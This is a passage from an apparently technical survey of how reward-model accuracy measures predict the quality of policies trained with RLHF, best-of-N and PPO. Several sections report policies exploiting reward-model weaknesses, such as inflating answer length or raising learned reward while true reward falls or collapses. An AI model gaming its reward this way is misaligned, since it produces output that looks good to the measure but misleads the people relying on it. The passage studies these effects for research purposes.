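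Longer training may also expose problems that a short run misses. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a mechanism that counters drift by shifting weight away from any part of the reward signal that starts to dominate. After one pass over the data, runs with and without it were within a point of each other. Between the second and fifth passes, the runs without it lost 8 to 9 points on AlpacaEval, while those with it kept improving.

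Changing the prompts can change the information a fixed reward needs, even when the property it judges stays the same. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the initial policy mostly failed, their reward gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The resulting policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key, though a gap that small could be chance. They propose adjusting the probabilities again using about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, far fewer than they would need to train a new reward model.

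## Which measured accuracy predicts the trained policy's quality

The most direct test of which pairs matter is to measure many reward models' accuracy on several sets of test pairs, train a policy on each reward model, and see which accuracy best predicts policy quality. If accuracy on all pairs is necessary, a reward model's worst errors should best predict policy quality. If the policy's own pairs matter most, accuracy on its samples should predict best, and if the candidates matter most, accuracy among the top responses should. The experiments so far don't test pessimism, because they all train policies without it.

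### Four measures

Most benchmarks report ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. The result depends on the choice of pairs. For the three reward models in the example with responses A to D, four measures give four different orders:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed test set (each of the six pairs once) | 83% | 83% | 50% |
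| Accuracy on pairs of π_ref's samples | 99.8% | 88.9% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy on the top two responses, A and B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Largest pair error | 3.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.2 | 3 |

The second row ignores pairs of identical responses. None of the four measures ranks the models by regret. Accuracy on samples from π_ref makes model 3, the worst, look almost as good as model 1, because D rarely appears in them.

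Accuracy on the policy's samples also depends on when developers measure it. With a KL penalty of β = 0.25, training on model 3 produces a policy that gives D 93% of the time, and model 3's accuracy on that policy's samples is about 2%. Studies that use this measure generally sample from the policy before training, because it is the only policy a developer has when choosing a reward model. They therefore don't test whether accuracy should be measured again as training changes the policy.

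### Benchmark accuracy as a predictor

In 2024, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* compared ten reward models that differed in how many training labels the researchers had flipped. Each model in turn served as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 combinations. The outcome was the gain in true reward from optimising the learned reward, divided by the gain from optimising the true reward directly.

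Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used public test set, had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. A Spearman correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relation.

Reward models trained with some labels flipped at random behaved differently even when their accuracy was similar. With one choice of true reward, best-of-N selection caused almost no overoptimisation, but with another, the true reward eventually fell for nearly every learned reward. Accuracy should be a good predictor of policy quality in this setting, because random flips produce reward models that differ mainly in how noisy they are. If rewards and noise are independent and normally distributed, accuracy determines how much of any gain in learned reward is real. The share is half at 75% accuracy and about 90% at 90% accuracy.

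Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human judgement as the outcome in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used each of nine public reward models to choose training pairs from 16 responses per prompt, for 8,000 prompts. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set of pairs with DPO and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. Four policies scored slightly below the original model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

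Accuracy on an earlier set of human votes was the best predictor. Its Pearson correlation with the outcome, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 0.77. Accuracy at recognising correct answers to mathematics, coding and other checkable questions predicted the outcome less well. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the outcome, but most of the nine models scored high on RewardBench, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation less reliable.

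With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures, so the best one probably looks better than it is. The earlier votes and most of the training prompts came from the same platform as the final votes. The result may therefore show that test pairs should resemble the final evaluation, not that they should come from any particular policy.

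### Best-of-N is easier to predict than reinforcement learning

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, in which most questions have one correct response and three wrong ones. They also had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses from one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to questions on mathematics, coding, facts and other subjects. The models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

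The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted worse policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, so a policy's collapse after that checkpoint did not affect the reported result.

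A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered more than the reward model's score. Reward models built on a different base model from the policy's produced much worse policies, and some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also produced worse policies. Malik and colleagues found a similar pattern with other benchmarks. They recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of using that reward model directly.

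The difference between best-of-N and PPO fits the theory. Best-of-N with 16 samples stays close to the responses that the test covers, and it uses only the order of the scores, which ranking accuracy measures. PPO can move much further from those responses, and its updates also depend on the size of the score differences.

Benchmark accuracy can also fail to predict best-of-N results. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites a study in which the correlations between best-of-N results and scores on RewardBench and similar tests ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual's preferences, reports a much higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks. This may again be because the test matches the final evaluation.

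A reward model's size can affect the trained policy in ways that benchmark scores don't show. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters using the same recipe. The largest produced the best policy on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult user prompts, but a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better result. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while response length stayed much more stable with the largest model.

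### Which test pairs predict best

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also varied the source of the test pairs. For PPO, accuracy on the initial policy's own responses correlated with the outcome at 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for responses from three other models and 0.61 for the original RewardBench pairs. This advantage is about as large as the margin of error. For best-of-N, accuracy on the policy's own responses had the lowest correlation of the five sets, at 0.64.

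The quality of the responses mattered more. The paper sorted several responses to each prompt by true reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on pairs of a high-ranked and a middle-ranked response predicted PPO results best. For best-of-N, accuracy on pairs of a middle-ranked and a low-ranked response was a better predictor. PPO improves the policy more than best-of-N does, so by the end of training the reward model mostly scores good responses.

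*Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports the same conclusion for rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a response. Revising the rubrics to distinguish between excellent responses raised their accuracy on high-reward pairs from 40.3% to as much as 49.2%, and the trained policies showed a similar pattern of improvement. Revising them with merely good responses helped more on low-reward pairs. This is good evidence that accuracy among strong responses matters for reinforcement learning, though the most informative pairs to label may still include worse responses.

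Frick and colleagues provide the best evidence that avoiding large errors matters. They divided the test prompts into categories, such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics, and found that a reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average performance did. For accuracy, the correlation with the votes rose to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category during training. But accuracy within a category is also an average, and it would hardly change if the reward model overrated one rare response such as D.

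### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Even a reward model that orders every pair correctly can produce a poor policy in the training time available. Suppose model 4 scores A, B, C and D at 0.02, 0.018, 0 and −3. These scores span about the same range as the true rewards and are in the right order, so a policy that maximised them would always give A.

Training would take a long time to get there. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per response, and there is no KL penalty, policy gradient raises A's parameter at the rate

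π(A)·(r̂(A) − average learned reward).

This rate starts at 0.126 with the true rewards. It starts about 80 times lower, at 0.0016, with model 4, because model 4 gives nearly the same score to all the responses that π_ref usually produces.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this result. They define reward variance as the variance of the learned reward over the policy's responses to a prompt, which equals half the mean squared difference between two independent responses. For a standard language model, the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least of order

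**(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3).**

The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small training steps, and its constants depend on the language model, the response length and the KL penalty.

The proof starts from the fact that the policy gradient depends on reward differences between the policy's own responses. If those differences are small, so is the gradient. Razin and colleagues then show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

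A second theorem covers policies with a separate parameter for each response. For any such initial policy, there is a reward model that orders every pair correctly but takes arbitrarily long to improve the policy. There is also one that orders almost every pair incorrectly but improves the policy quickly, because it scores one good response much higher than the rest. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy, since a reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's poorly. With best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

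Pair errors show part of the problem that ranking accuracy misses. For example, Model 4 underestimates the difference between A and C by 1.98. But small pair errors don't guarantee fast training either, because the true rewards of the policy's usual responses may be close together.

Razin and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the initial policy and from UltraFeedback. A sixth kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but compressed the differences between its scores. They put all the scores on the same scale before measuring variance.

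| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the initial policy's pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
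| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Over the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models than under the true reward, and could fall.

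Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's pairs and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The artificial sixth model has perfect accuracy and very low variance, so the negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's pairs rise together, so their results don't show which of the two matters. The models trained on more of the policy's own responses separated those responses more clearly, which suggests another reason to label them.

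High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama families. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in learned reward, but not in true reward. The best reward model differed between policies and wasn't always the most accurate one.

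### Mistakes that speed up training

Some reward model mistakes can make training faster. In the four-response example, π_ref produces B three times as often as A. Even with the true rewards, policy gradient at first raises B's parameter about 2.5 times as fast as A's, so the policy tends to concentrate on B before it shifts to A. If a reward model wrongly scored B at −1, B's parameter would fall and A's would rise faster than any other.

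Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. They found a similar effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints, one of which might be starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both.

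They used this theory to design a harm-aware accuracy. It ignores a misordered pair if the worse response's learned reward is below the average for the policy's samples, since training is unlikely to make that response more common. They tested it by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the outcome better than ordinary accuracy, but no version had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Giving more weight to pairs that the initial policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help. These correlations are low even though Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the prompts used for training. The figures in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* are higher, perhaps in large part because its reward models differed mainly in one respect.

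### Correct choices for the wrong reasons

A reward model may choose the better response because of a feature that happens to correlate with quality in the test set. Training can then increase that feature without improving the responses. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) studied this in generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing a response.

Two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on three benchmarks. Yet policies trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while those trained with RRM-32B collapsed, even though the learned reward rose in both cases. On one of the benchmarks, HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an unsound explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. An unsound explanation might be that a sympathetic reply is better because it uses bullet points.

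Lai and colleagues then counted a choice as correct only if the explanation given for it matched a reference explanation written by Gemini 3 Pro. Across their reward models, this stricter accuracy correlated with the trained policies' average scores at 0.92 to 0.96, while ordinary accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38.

The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the published HelpSteer3 scores give a correlation of about 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter version. Checking explanations may therefore be most useful for spotting a reward model that will fail badly. Lai and colleagues trained four of those six models themselves, so the result needs testing on a wider range of models.

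### Too few reward models and no direct measure of quality

Training a policy on every reward model takes a lot of compute, so apart from the best-of-N tests, these tests use at most 17 reward models. Public reward models also differ in size, base model, training data and score scale. A measure can predict the trained policy's quality because it tracks one of these differences, even if the pairs it uses have no special importance. To test whether the pairs themselves matter, researchers would need reward models that differ only in which pairs they get wrong. The experiment with different mixtures of training pairs comes close, but changing the mixture also changed the reward variance.

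*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that when a reward model is judged by the policy it trains, the result also depends on the algorithm, the amount of computation and many other settings. A short run may favour a reward model with high variance, while a long one may expose errors on rare responses. This could explain some of the disagreement between studies, as could Fluri and colleagues' theoretical result that low average error does not rule out high regret.

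Several of the studies also replace human judgement with a reward model, as Gao and colleagues did in their work on overoptimisation. If a learned reward shares ArmoRM's preference for a certain style, it will appear accurate and its policies will appear good, whatever people think of them. Human votes don't fully solve this, because people may repeat their labelling mistakes when they evaluate the policy.

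Agnihotri and Kapoor's design changes only the reward between runs. With many more reward models, it could show which accuracy measure predicts the trained policy's success in mathematics, where answers can be checked. It could not show this for tasks where quality is a matter of human preference.
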